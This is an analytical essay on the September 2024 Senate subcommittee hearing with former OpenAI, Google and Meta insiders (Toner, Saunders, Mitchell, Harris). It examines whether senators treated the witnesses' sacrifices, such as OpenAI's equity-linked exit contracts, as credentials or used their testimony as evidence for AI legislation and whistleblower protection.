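# Former AI company insiders before the US Senate in September 2024, and whether lawmakers used their sacrifices or their evidence

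## The hearing and the question it raises

On 17 September 2024, a US Senate subcommittee heard testimony from four people who had worked for, or helped to govern, OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT), Google or Meta, and had since left. The hearing, *Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives*, came in a year when several employees had left AI companies and criticised them in public, some making personal sacrifices to do so. Lawmakers in Washington and California were then working on rules for AI, including protections for employees who report dangers. Lawmakers can point to what such people gave up by leaving or speaking, or they can use what those people said. A single sentence of thanks may do both, so telling which one lawmakers relied on requires a close reading of speeches, letters and bills.

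The Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law is part of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, presided, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024). Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was the ranking member, meaning the senior member from the minority party. The witnesses were:

- **Helen Toner**, a policy researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 to 2023.
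- **William Saunders**, who spent three years at OpenAI researching how people can understand and control AI systems, and resigned in February 2024.
- **Margaret Mitchell**, a computer scientist and former Google researcher, by then at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.
- **David Evan Harris**, who worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta from 2018 to 2023, and later advised California legislators.

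This was the subcommittee's sixth hearing on AI in that Congress, according to the advance notice from Senator Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. The first, in May 2023, featured Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The notice advertised the witnesses' firsthand experience of the industry and did not mention what any of them had lost.

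### The framework the senators brought with them

Blumenthal and Hawley already had a plan. They had announced an outline for a federal AI law on 8 September 2023, as the privacy-law blog Inside Privacy reported in *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The text from Senator Blumenthal's office has five parts:

- **Licensing.** Companies that develop advanced general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence they would have to manage risks, test models before release and report harmful incidents, and the body could audit them.
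- **Liability.** The oversight body and private citizens could take companies to court over harms. Congress would make clear that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI.
- **National security.** Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries.
- **Transparency.** Developers would disclose information about training data, accuracy and limitations, tell users when they are dealing with an AI system, and watermark deepfakes. A public database would list serious incidents.
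- **Consumers and children.** People would have a right to human review of adverse AI decisions and control over their personal data, with strict limits on generative AI involving children.

The framework's five parts do not include whistleblower protection, so a senator who called for it after the hearing was adding to the plan, while one who called for licensing was repeating an existing position. The witnesses gave senators plenty of encouragement to add whistleblower protection. *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, written by an audience member for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, put it first among three recommendations that kept coming up, ahead of research and training, and of independent oversight. The writer had worked on whistleblower protection before, which may explain the order.

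The witnesses' testimony matched the framework unevenly. Justin Hendrix, editor of Tech Policy Press, published a lightly edited text of the proceedings the next day (Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*). In it, Saunders backs the framework's oversight body and transparency rules by name, and Harris hopes the whole framework will become law. Toner and Mitchell never mention it. Toner proposes six measures of her own. Two of them, liability and transparency, closely match the framework, and a third, outside audits, partly overlaps with it. The other three (whistleblower protection, public research on measuring AI and making it safe, and more technical expertise in government) go beyond it.

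### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Journalists report that OpenAI's exit contracts threaten departing staff with the loss of vested equity, a share in the company that they have already earned, unless they agree not to criticise it |
| June 2024 | Current and former AI company employees publish the Right to Warn letter, asking for freedom to voice concerns about risk |
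| End of August 2024 | California's legislature passes SB 1047, a safety bill for the most advanced AI models |
| 17 September 2024 | The Senate subcommittee hears Toner, Saunders, Mitchell and Harris |
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| Early 2025 | Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, introduces SB 53 |
| May 2025 | Senator Chuck Grassley introduces a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers |
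| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act |

The legislature had passed SB 1047 before the hearing, so the hearing cannot have shaped the bill, which Newsom vetoed twelve days later. If insiders influenced its whistleblower provisions, they did so before the hearing. Nobody mentions SB 1047 in Hendrix's transcript, although the bill was awaiting the governor's decision that day. The California bills that Harris discussed with the senators concerned election deepfakes.

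SB 53 and Grassley's bill came after the hearing, so it could have contributed to either. But the drafters could have relied only on the contract reports and the Right to Warn letter, which were also public by then.

### What a witness paid and what a witness knows

In an invented case, an engineer leaves a firm that makes lorry brakes and tells a committee that the firm skipped its cold-weather tests. Her contract lets the firm withhold a year's bonus from anyone who criticises it, and the firm withholds hers. The lost bonus is the *cost*, meaning what a witness loses or risks by leaving or speaking. The skipped tests are the *content*, meaning what a witness reports or recommends, which other people can judge without knowing the cost. Her years in the test laboratory gave her *insider access*, or first-hand knowledge from working in the company. A colleague who still works there and testifies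 under subpoena may have the same access but have lost or risked nothing.

Suppose one legislator tells the engineer, "You gave up a year's bonus to be here, and that is why I believe you about the brakes." This legislator treats the lost bonus as a credential. Another asks to see the contract and introduces a bill to void clauses like hers. He treats the lost bonus as part of the content of her testimony, as evidence of a problem that a law should fix. He doesn't have to trust or admire her, because he can read the clause himself, so it would be a mistake to count his bill as a tribute to her sacrifice.

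The first legislator's instinct has some basis. A *costly signal* is an act that observers believe because someone who did not mean it would have to give up too much to do it. Sincere and insincere people can make claims equally easily, so talk does little to tell them apart. Giving up a large sum is better evidence of sincerity, provided that sincere people are more willing to do it.

American evidence law contains a related idea. Federal courts normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. They make an exception for a *statement against interest*, one so damaging to the speaker's money or legal position that a reasonable person would make it only if they believed it. When the speaker cannot testify, this exception allows the jury to hear the statement, but the jury still has to decide whether it is true.

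A sacrifice can be strong evidence that a critic is sincere but weak evidence that the critic is right, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose a senator thinks a critic is as likely to be sincere as not. Suppose also that one in ten sincere critics would give up a fortune to speak, compared with one in a hundred insincere critics. After seeing the sacrifice, the senator should raise the odds that the critic is sincere from even to ten to one, or about 91 per cent. If the critic's claim is a forecast of a kind that sincere people get right 30 per cent of the time and insincere people 10 per cent, the senator's confidence in it should rise only from 20 per cent to 28 per cent.

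This arithmetic slightly underrates witnesses who gave up a lot to speak. People with strong evidence may be willing to sacrifice more, so a large sacrifice can be a sign of strong evidence. But people who are merely very certain will make large sacrifices too, and it is usually better to ask for the evidence directly. Those who resign and speak out also tend to be the most alarmed, while colleagues who saw the same facts and stayed do not appear as witnesses. And outsiders rarely know how much a critic lost overall, because the critic may gain a new job, an audience or a reputation.

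How much weight a witness's sacrifice deserves depends on the kind of claim. Saunders told the senators that for long periods weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him, or hundreds of colleagues, steal its most advanced systems. He also put the chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years at 10 per cent or more. The first claim describes his workplace, so his insider access matters a great deal and listeners mainly need to know that he is honest. The second is a forecast, which an honest person can easily get wrong. Mitchell, who had also worked inside a leading company, said at the same hearing that she did not know what human-level intelligence in an AI system would mean. Comparing what the two had given up would not settle that disagreement.

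### Witnesses as endorsers

A senator may also invite a witness mainly to support an existing plan, wanting neither the sacrifice nor the information. In September 2023, days after releasing the framework, Blumenthal openly called his hearings "a means to that end", meaning legislation. He added that more hearings would follow, to build a coalition by informing colleagues, according to the official record in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025). He also invited criticism of the framework and hoped for legislation by the end of that year.

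A year later there was still no bill text, and Blumenthal told the 2024 hearing that he hoped to have it "very, very shortly". He again asked how the framework might be improved. But when Senator Dick Durbin asked whether government could regulate AI at all, Harris referred him to the "excellent" Blumenthal–Hawley framework. Durbin replied, "I was hoping you would say that", and Blumenthal thanked him for his support. Harris also gave a substantive explanation of licensing, liability and the labelling of AI-made content, all of which were already in the framework.

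Scholars of policymaking have long distinguished between uses of this kind. In a 1979 article, summarised in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, the sociologist Carol Weiss identified seven meanings of "using" research. Later accounts often reduce these to three. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) defines them, drawing on Weiss and two other scholars. *Instrumental* use means applying evidence directly to a decision. *Conceptual* use means that evidence changes how officials think about a problem. *Tactical* use, also called *political* or *symbolic* use, includes citing a study to support a bill that its sponsor already favours.

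Weiss's longer list separates political from tactical uses of research, a distinction the short list loses. In her political model, officials have already taken a position and use research to support it, so the findings still matter. In her tactical model, the findings hardly matter, and an agency may associate itself with well-known researchers for the prestige. A senator who quotes a witness to argue for licensing fits the political model, while one who wants only to be seen beside brave people fits the tactical one.

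Weiss was writing about social science research, so her scheme does not account for what a witness sacrifices. She thought direct influence was rare because it requires a well-defined decision, officials with the power to make it, and clear information that reaches them in time and does not offend strong political interests. The senators at the hearing had no bill text before them. California's legislators had bills, amendments and votes, and a drafter there could have changed a clause because of something an insider said. This kind of instrumental use, if it happened at all, is more likely to have happened in Sacramento.

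The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) gives two reasons for caution. The categories blur into one another, and nobody can observe how officials think. Officials themselves probably could not say exactly how they used a piece of evidence. The report also quotes the political scientist William Gormley, who holds that officials use science more often to justify an opinion they already have than to form a new one. Endorsement is therefore to be expected and is not scandalous. The Council points out that a politician who argues from evidence makes that evidence harder for opponents to ignore.

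### What would count as evidence

Since motives are out of reach, the evidence has to come from words, and from what changed after them.

| Use | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost as a credential | A lawmaker gives a loss or risk as the reason to believe or honour a witness | The remark works just as well with the loss left out |
| Cost as evidence of a problem | A lawmaker treats a contract, threat or dismissal as something to investigate or outlaw | Mention of the loss leads only to thanks |
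| Insider access | A lawmaker cites where the witness worked or what the witness saw there | The praise would fit an outside expert equally well |
| Content, used instrumentally | A letter or clause adopts a specific claim or proposal from a witness | The lawmaker's earlier texts already contain it |
| Content, used conceptually | A lawmaker begins to describe the problem as the witness did | The same description appears in older speeches |
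| Endorsement | A lawmaker seeks or cites support for an existing plan, which then stays as it was | The plan changes in response to the witness |

One speech can supply evidence for several rows. A senator might praise a witness's courage and then ask about security flaws, and the question would still count. The strength of the evidence also depends on the kind of document it comes from. Senators are routinely courteous to witnesses at hearings, so a compliment there is weak evidence of what influenced anyone. A clause in a bill is stronger evidence that lawmakers wanted the rule, though it may not show who persuaded them.

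Silence is even harder to interpret, because much of the contact between witnesses and lawmakers happens in private. Mitchell said at the hearing that she had met with congressional staff. What she told them could have appeared in a senator's question or a draft bill without credit.

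## What the witnesses had given up, and what they said about it

None of the four witnesses told the subcommittee that speaking out had cost them money. Saunders came closest by describing a contract under which departing OpenAI staff risked losing their equity. Mitchell talked about the danger of losing a job without mentioning that Google had dismissed her. Toner had lost a board seat and Harris had left Meta, but neither presented this as a sacrifice.

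### Saunders and OpenAI's exit contract

Saunders resigned in February 2024, giving up his salary and whatever equity he would have earned by staying. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he explained that he had "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI" (artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI system about as capable as a human across most work).

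His prepared statement does not mention the equity he had already earned, or any contract. In it, he asks for "a clear point of contact" and legal protection for employees who blow the whistle, but does not describe his own position. He did attach the Right to Warn letter, which he had signed. The letter's first demand is that AI companies stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and stop retaliating against critics "by hindering any vested economic benefit", but it does not name a company that had done this.

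OpenAI's exit agreement came up only in Blumenthal's second round of questions, when he noted that several witnesses had mentioned whistleblowers and invited them to say more. According to Hendrix's transcript, Saunders replied that OpenAI gave every departing employee a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. He said employees would lose all their equity if they refused to sign, and that those who signed had to keep the agreement secret.

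The journalist Kelsey Piper had reported the same terms in Vox in May 2024. Together, the two accounts show how the arrangement worked:

1. OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that gave them a share of the company's profits. The units vested over time, so a long-serving employee had already earned many of them.
2. When employees left, OpenAI asked them to sign a release that included the non-disparagement clause, which had no end date.
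3. OpenAI's equity documents allowed it to cancel the vested units of anyone who did not sign.
4. The release also barred those who signed from revealing that it existed.

The threat to equity gave people a strong reason to sign. Because of the secrecy term, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing critical was content or bound by contract. Current employees had little chance of learning about the terms before their own last day. Saunders told the senators that he found out when he resigned.

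OpenAI backed down within a week of Piper's first report. Altman wrote on X that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He acknowledged that the exit papers had included a provision for cancelling it, but said he had not known about it. Piper then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI this power. The company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. It also released most of them from the non-disparagement clause, but not those whose agreements also barred OpenAI from criticising them.

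Altman's claim that OpenAI never took anyone's equity is compatible with Saunders's account. A threat to take equity can keep people quiet even if the company never acts on it, and the company has no reason to act on it against people who sign.

Saunders did not tell the senators whether he had signed or what had become of his equity. The threat was in force when he resigned in February, so he had to choose between promising silence and risking his equity. By September OpenAI had publicly withdrawn the threat, so testifying was less of a financial risk than it would have been in the spring. His description of the contract is good evidence whether or not he signed, since Altman had admitted that the provision existed. Saunders also used the contract as evidence and did not ask for credit. He said it had "opened my eyes" to the legal position of employees who want to discuss problems, and went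 straight on to the protections they need.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the best-known person to refuse the contract, was not a witness, though he and Saunders had written a joint letter about SB 1047 the month before. He worked on AI governance at OpenAI and resigned in April 2024, having lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached AGI. Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* put the equity he risked by not signing at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, calls him "the catalyst" in its account of how public discussion of insiders' right to warn changed that spring. He refused before OpenAI backed down, when he had every reason to expect to lose the money, which is strong evidence that he was sincere. The company's later promise covered people who had not signed, so he appears to have kept the equity.

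### Toner's duty of confidentiality

On 17 November 2023, Toner and three other OpenAI directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days under an agreement in which Toner gave up her board seat. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) referred to all this only as "the well-documented events of last November".

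She lost a position with formal authority over one of the world's leading AI companies, but probably little money. She told the senators that she had worked full-time at CSET while serving on the board, and OpenAI's public description of its structure said that independent directors like her held no equity. If she held none, she had no vested units that the company could threaten to take away.

Toner's career also shows no obvious lasting damage. In April 2026, as interim executive director of CSET, she testified to the full Judiciary Committee about Chinese theft of American technology (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). None of this was certain in November 2023, when much of the industry was angry with the directors who had removed Altman.

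She was still bound by duties of confidentiality, which affected what the senators heard. Blumenthal acknowledged that there were limits on what she could discuss, but asked what lay behind her written remark that OpenAI had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". She answered with two incidents that journalists had already reported. Hawley then asked about her earlier statement that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. She said she would elaborate as far as she could "without breaching any confidentiality obligations", and returned to one of those incidents.

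Hawley tried again. He read out Altman's assurances to the Senate about safety testing and asked whether they were accurate. Toner said the company's activities could accurately be described that way. She then turned to who makes such decisions and under what pressures, and added that she was not referring to specific incidents at OpenAI.

The incidents the former director described had already been reported in the press, but because she had served on the board, she could say that they were typical of what she had seen. She did not explain what her obligations were, or whether they came from a contract or from her role as a director, and no senator asked.

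### Mitchell's dismissal from Google

Mitchell founded Google's Ethical AI team and led it with Timnit Gebru, another computer scientist. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of large language models that the two had written with others. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Mitchell publicly criticised the company's treatment of Gebru. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential files outside the company.

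Senators could not have learned about this from her testimony. In *Written Testimony*, Mitchell (2024) credited "the kindness and support of Google executives" for the creation of her team. She described hiring Gebru and cited the paper, then wrote that she had "since continued my work" and joined Hugging Face. There she was "permitted", for the first time, to study how her field connected with policy. The word "permitted" suggests that earlier employers had not allowed such work, but she left the word out of her spoken testimony.

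Her written testimony does discuss retaliation, in general terms. Most American workers are employed "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for almost any reason or none. A company can therefore punish a whistleblower and claim it had another reason. Mitchell concluded that, as far as she understood, whistleblower protections are "currently virtually meaningless".

At the hearing, she said that for a worker considering whistleblowing, it is "you and you alone against a company making a ton of money", with lawyers ready to do harm after the smallest mistake. She added that the worker might lose the job and then be unable to pay for a lawyer. The only point she openly drew from her own experience was that she had had to teach herself when speaking out counts as whistleblowing and when it breaches a confidentiality agreement. She wanted an agency that employees could call with a hypothetical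 question, and suggested that companies explain whistleblowing to new staff.

Anyone who knew what happened to Mitchell at Google in 2021 may have heard her account of the lone worker as autobiography, though she never said it was. Her argument holds up without her personal history, since a lawyer could check what she said about at-will employment. If she had told that history, the senators would have had a disputed case to examine, with Google alleging misconduct and her supporters alleging retaliation.

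Mitchell and Harris also described how staying at a company to work on safety can hold back a career. Blumenthal asked whether companies reward employees for this work. Mitchell replied that nobody gets promoted for "the bad headlines that never exist", so people who work on safety rise more slowly than their peers and seldom reach positions where they could change the company. Harris recalled an acquaintance who avoided teams like his because their best result was that nothing happened, which left nothing to put in a performance review. The employees affected may never resign or speak in public, so their setbacks are easy to miss when hearings focus on people who do.

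### How Harris left Meta

In *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*, Harris (2024) named the two teams he had worked on before leaving Meta in 2023, Civic Integrity and Responsible AI. "Today, those teams do not exist", he wrote. He said that binding regulation had been his priority since leaving. He did not say why he left or whose decision it was, and mentioned no contract, threat or lost equity.

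Harris may have resigned, or Meta may have laid him off. Tech Policy Press' contributor page *David Evan Harris* lists him as a research manager on the responsible AI team. TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* reported that Meta laid off some of the team's members earlier in 2023 and split up the rest late that year. These dates fit either explanation. The closure of both teams supports his point that companies were cutting safety staff, however he left.

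### Whether all four left over safety

Midway through the hearing, Blumenthal said that all the witnesses "have left companies, AI companies based on concerns about commitment to safety". He then quoted Jan Leike, who had resigned that May as head of OpenAI's team for controlling very advanced AI, and asked whether the witnesses agreed with Leike's criticisms.

Saunders fits the description exactly, and Toner fits it in part. Hawley said he understood that she had left partly because she felt unable to oversee Altman and his safety decisions, and she did not dispute this. But her immediate reason for leaving was that she and other directors had removed Altman and then lost the struggle that followed. She gave up her board seat as part of the settlement.

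Blumenthal's description is wrong about Mitchell. She had raised concerns about the harm AI might do, and they may have contributed to her dismissal, but Google made the decision. Harris's testimony neither supports Blumenthal's description of him nor rules it out.

None of the witnesses corrected Blumenthal, who had moved straight on to his question about Leike. Later he described them more loosely as insiders who had "left companies or disassociated yourself with them in one way or another", which was true of all four. He may have spoken carelessly the first time. He had been more careful in his formal introductions, where he gave safety concerns as the reason for Saunders's departure and offered no reason for the others.

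The error matters to anyone who treats giving up a job as evidence of sincerity. People who are dismissed did not choose to give up their jobs, and they may have a grievance that affects what they say. A dismissal can still reveal a problem if the company was punishing criticism. The senators would have had to ask Mitchell about 2021 to find out whether that had happened to her, and none did.

### What the witnesses still had at stake

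Hawley contrasted the witnesses with company executives, who he said had a financial interest in describing AI optimistically. The four witnesses had no obvious reason to flatter the industry, but they had interests of their own.

Harris was the most open about his stake in regulation. As an adviser to the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, an advocacy group, he had helped write two bills on election deepfakes that were awaiting Governor Newsom's signature. He told Senator Amy Klobuchar what the bills would do and added "fingers crossed"; Newsom signed both that day. In his written statement, Harris also warned senators that lobbyists would try to weaken their legislation, and urged them to consult unbiased experts: "We are out there. Use us." He was therefore recommending a kind of law he had helped write, and offering to help with more. He had disclosed this interest, and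 it was not obviously financial.

Mitchell's interest was more commercial, because rules for openly released models directly affect the business of a host like Hugging Face. The Senate Judiciary Committee's witness list gave only her former post at Google, but Blumenthal mentioned Hugging Face when he introduced her and said she was appearing in a personal capacity.

Mitchell's potential conflict came up when Harris criticised her employer, Hugging Face. He said it still hosted copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator whose training data included images of child sexual abuse, according to Stanford researchers. Mitchell said she had not known this and offered to follow up. She also pointed out that searching for such images may itself be illegal, and asked for the government's help.

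When Blumenthal asked about open-source AI, Mitchell said openness is a matter of degree and described her work at Hugging Face on restricting risky models to users who identify themselves or complete training. Harris, by contrast, wanted no exemptions from AI laws for models that anyone can download, because a developer can never get them back. Mitchell's approach would suit her employer better, which is a reason to check her argument but not to dismiss it, since she had helped build such restrictions and knew how they work. Her call for mandatory documentation raises a similar issue because she helped invent model cards, a widely used format for documenting AI models.

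Toner had a more personal stake. If OpenAI's internal safeguards were as fragile as she said, the board's decision to remove Altman looks easier to defend. This does not make her wrong, but she was testifying about a conflict she had taken part in and lost.

How to interpret Saunders's testimony depends on whether he still held his equity. If he did, his warnings could have lowered its value, so they would deserve some extra trust, as a statement against interest does. If he had lost it, he had given up a lot for his independence and had a reason to resent the company. The senators heard him describe the contract but never asked whether he had kept the equity.

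## How the senators spoke of the witnesses

The senators described the four witnesses mainly as insiders who had seen AI companies at work and as people who had acted on conscience. Nobody on the subcommittee mentioned a sum of money, called a witness's departure a loss, or took up the threat to departing OpenAI employees' equity. Of the seven senators who spoke, only Blumenthal and Hawley remarked on the witnesses' motives, conduct or inside experience.

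### Counting the remarks

The counts below come from Hendrix's transcript. They cover each sentence in which a senator described a witness as a person, sorted into four classes:

- **Courage or conscience.** The senator praises a witness's character, thanks a witness for choosing to speak, or says that a witness left a company because of worries about safety.
- **Lack of financial interest.** The senator says that a witness does not stand to gain from praising AI.
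- **Insider access.** The senator points to what a witness saw or learned inside a company.
- **Concrete loss.** The senator names something a witness lost or stood to lose, such as money, a job or legal safety.

The same sentence can fall into two classes. The counts leave out general thanks, praise for a witness's intelligence or testimony, bare career facts in the introductions, and phrases such as "in your experience" inside a question.

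| Class | Blumenthal | Hawley | Five other senators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courage or conscience | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Lack of financial interest | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Insider access | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Concrete loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These 14 entries come from only ten sentences, seven by Blumenthal and three by Hawley. Courage or conscience leads insider access by seven to six, but only because the class is broad. Two of its seven sentences use the language of virtue ("conscience" in one, "courage" in the other), two thank the witnesses for choosing to speak, and three give a reason why somebody left. If the class included only the language of virtue, insider access would lead by six to two.

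The count of zero for concrete loss also depends on how loss is defined. Four of the ten sentences mention that witnesses had left their companies, and people usually lose something when they leave a job. But the senators presented the departures as facts about the witnesses' motives or background, and never said what anyone had lost by leaving.

Hendrix's text is lightly edited and has obvious slips, such as "San Altman" for Sam Altman, so single words may differ from the recording. In one important phrase, Hendrix has Blumenthal saying "experts of conscience and conviction", while the Whistleblowers Blog's *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* quotes him as saying "experts of conviction". Errors of this size could move a sentence from one class to another, but they are unlikely to have hidden a whole remark about lost pay or equity.

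### Blumenthal on conscience and firsthand knowledge

Blumenthal opened with the phrase about conscience and conviction. Soon afterwards, he said he wanted to hear from the witnesses because of their work for Meta, Google and OpenAI. They "saw firsthand how those companies dealt with safety issues", he said, including what the companies did well. He never gave conscience or courage as a reason for listening to them. He described all four as people involved in developing AI, which overstated Toner's role, since she had overseen OpenAI from its board.

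In his formal introductions, he said less about their inside experience than this opening would suggest. He mentioned Toner's seat on OpenAI's board, Mitchell's research posts at Microsoft and Google, and Saunders's three years at OpenAI. But he described only Harris's teaching, writing and policy advice, leaving out the five years at Facebook and Meta that made him an insider. The Senate Judiciary Committee's witness list was also uneven, giving former posts for Mitchell and Saunders but current ones for Toner and Harris.

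In his introductory remarks, Blumenthal said that Saunders had resigned over safety. This statement belongs in the conscience category, though it also introduced the subject of Saunders's testimony to the other senators.

The word "courage" came up once, when Blumenthal told the witnesses after the introductions that "you are insiders who have the courage to come forward". He credited the thought to Hawley, but in the transcript Hawley had thanked them only for being "willing to speak up". Blumenthal praised all four witnesses this way, though their histories were very different, and did not say what any of them had needed courage to face.

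Blumenthal led up to Jan Leike's criticisms of OpenAI by claiming that all four witnesses had left over safety concerns. He used the departures more as a sign of trouble inside the companies than as a credit to the people who had left. This is reasonable if people really did leave for the reason he gave.

He later described them more loosely as insiders, which counts only towards insider access. In closing, he thanked them for their perspective as insiders and said they had "chosen to give us the benefit" of it. Because that sentence mentions their choice to speak, it belongs in the first class as well as the third, though the compliment is mild.

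Blumenthal came closest to raising a witness's personal risk when he acknowledged the limits on what Toner could discuss, but he did not ask what would happen if she broke them. In his opening speech, he had also talked about money and said that the "careers of smart, motivated people are on the line", but he was describing the pressure to rush products to market and meant people still working in the industry.

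### Hawley's argument about financial interest

Hawley gave the hearing's only argument for trusting the witnesses over other people. He said the subcommittee had heard many executives make "rosy predictions" about AI, and that the executives always seemed to have a large financial interest in what they were saying. The witnesses had worked inside the same companies but did not have "quite the vested interest in painting that rosy picture", so the senators could use their testimony to start testing the executives' promises. He then thanked the witnesses for being willing to speak up and to give Americans "a window into what's actually happening".

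The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a company tests its models properly. An executive with a fortune in company stock might vouch for the testing 95 per cent of the time if it is good and 90 per cent of the time if it is poor. The executive's endorsement should therefore raise the senator's confidence in the testing only from 50 to about 51 per cent. Suppose also that a former employee with no stake in the company would criticise the testing 60 per cent of the time if it is poor and 20 per cent of the time if it is good. That employee's criticism should raise the senator's estimate of the chance that the testing is poor from 50 to 75 per cent.

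The former employee in this example has not given anything up. Someone who left on good terms, kept every share and then sold them all would suit Hawley's argument as well as someone who had lost their savings. Having no reason to praise a product removes a reason for distrust, whereas giving something up to criticise it is a costly signal, which is supposed to supply a positive reason for trust.

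Criticism might be slightly stronger evidence if speaking out required a large sacrifice. Some people with weak evidence or a grudge would keep quiet, though so would some with good evidence. Suppose 40 per cent of insiders would now speak if the testing were poor and 10 per cent if it were good. Given criticism, the chance of poor testing would then be 80 per cent, slightly above the earlier 75. But a committee would hear from fewer of the people who had seen poor testing, and it would learn less from silence if nobody came forward. Senators who want information therefore have little reason to want critics to make sacrifices, even if the sacrifices make each critic slightly more believable.

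Hawley's argument can also conflict with the argument from sacrifice. If Saunders had held OpenAI equity, his warnings would have been more credible, but he would also have had a stake in the rosy picture, so Hawley's description would not have fitted him.

The word "quite" was a sensible qualification, because Mitchell worked at Hugging Face. Hawley also said only that the witnesses lacked the executives' reason for cheerleading, not that they had no interests of their own.

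The way the panel was chosen also limited how far it could test the executives' promises. The subcommittee picked the witnesses, and its leaders already had a plan for regulation. With many former employees to choose from, they could have found four critics whether the companies were behaving well or badly, so the fact that all four favoured regulation is weak evidence that it was needed. This objection applies less to specific claims, because how the senators found a witness does not determine whether that person's account of a skipped safety check is true.

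His picture of the executives was also incomplete. Blumenthal had just said that industry leaders had warned of serious risks, and that Altman had described his worst fear as AI causing significant harm to the world. Executives who warn about their own products seem to be speaking against their financial interest, but their warnings may also advertise how powerful the products are. Toner said at the hearing that public and policy conversations often treat talk of human-level AI as either science fiction or marketing.

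Hawley distrusted executives because they would profit if people believed them, but late in the hearing Blumenthal treated self-interest as a reason to believe businesses. He said they had told him for 20 or 30 years that they wanted clear and stable rules, and "I take them at their word", because clear rules ought to be in their rational interest. The two positions are compatible, since a company's interests are a poor guide to whether its product is safe but a fairly good guide to what it wants from Congress. However, Harris had just given a reason to doubt even what companies say they want from Congress, testifying that chief executives called for regulation while their lobbyists tried to kill or weaken the bills.

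Hawley's third remark about a witness was about why Toner had left OpenAI's board. The questions that followed, about Altman and safety testing, relied on her having been on the board and would have made just as much sense if she had left on friendly terms.

### The other five senators

Dick Durbin, John Kennedy, Amy Klobuchar, Alex Padilla and Marsha Blackburn said very little about the witnesses as people. Durbin asked Mitchell whether she had worked mainly in the private sector, because he wanted to know whether federal employees would have the expertise to regulate people like her. Padilla thanked the panel and complimented Mitchell on comparing training a model to baking a cake. Klobuchar and Blackburn went straight to journalism, elections, privacy and their own bills.

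When Harris thanked Kennedy for a question, Kennedy replied that there was no need for thanks and Harris could just answer it. He later called the witnesses "extraordinarily bright", a compliment that was not specific to former AI company insiders. He then complained that the American people did not understand what the witnesses were talking about and that he often did not either.

Saunders described OpenAI's exit contract, and its threat to equity, only after all five of these senators had finished their questions. Hawley does not speak in the transcript after that point either. The senators might have read about the contract in the press, but no witness had raised it while they were asking questions, so the hearing does not show that they knew about the threat and ignored it.

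Blumenthal had asked Saunders for his account of the financial risk he took, and is the only senator known to have heard it. He responded, "Other thoughts, Ms. Mitchell?" and did not thank or praise Saunders for taking the risk. After Mitchell and Toner had answered, he picked up Toner's legal point about whistleblower laws and moved on to pay and promotion inside the companies. So he treated the most concrete cost described that afternoon as part of a discussion of the law.

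### Frances Haugen's hearing in October 2021

Blumenthal had praised a witness far more lavishly three years earlier. On 5 October 2021 he chaired a hearing of a different subcommittee, under the Senate Commerce Committee, where the only witness was Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook. She had given Congress internal company documents, including research on how Instagram affected teenagers. The official record is the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023). Its first 59 pages cover the opening statements, all of the first round of questions and part of the second.

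Senators described Haugen with the words "courage", "courageous" or "bravery" at least ten times in those pages. Blumenthal did so six times, Edward Markey twice, and Klobuchar and Brian Schatz once each. Markey also called her a "21st Century American hero". Several others, including Roger Wicker, Ben Ray Luján and Rick Scott, thanked her more plainly for coming forward.

The senators also talked about what might happen to Haugen. She had told them that she came forward "at great personal risk", and wrote in her statement that Facebook had "infinite resources, which it could use to destroy me". As soon as she finished, Blumenthal said, "Thank you for taking that personal risk", and promised to do everything possible to protect her from retaliation and from any legal action by Facebook. Retaliation and legal action are specific enough to count as concrete loss, a category with no entries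 in 2024, although in Haugen's case they were still only threats.

Blumenthal called Haugen a "compelling credible voice" and pointed out that she was "armed with documents and evidence". Even here, he did not ask anyone to believe her because of the risk she had taken. Nobody in those pages used Hawley's later argument about financial interest. The senators had Facebook's own research in front of them, so they had less need for an argument about who could be trusted.

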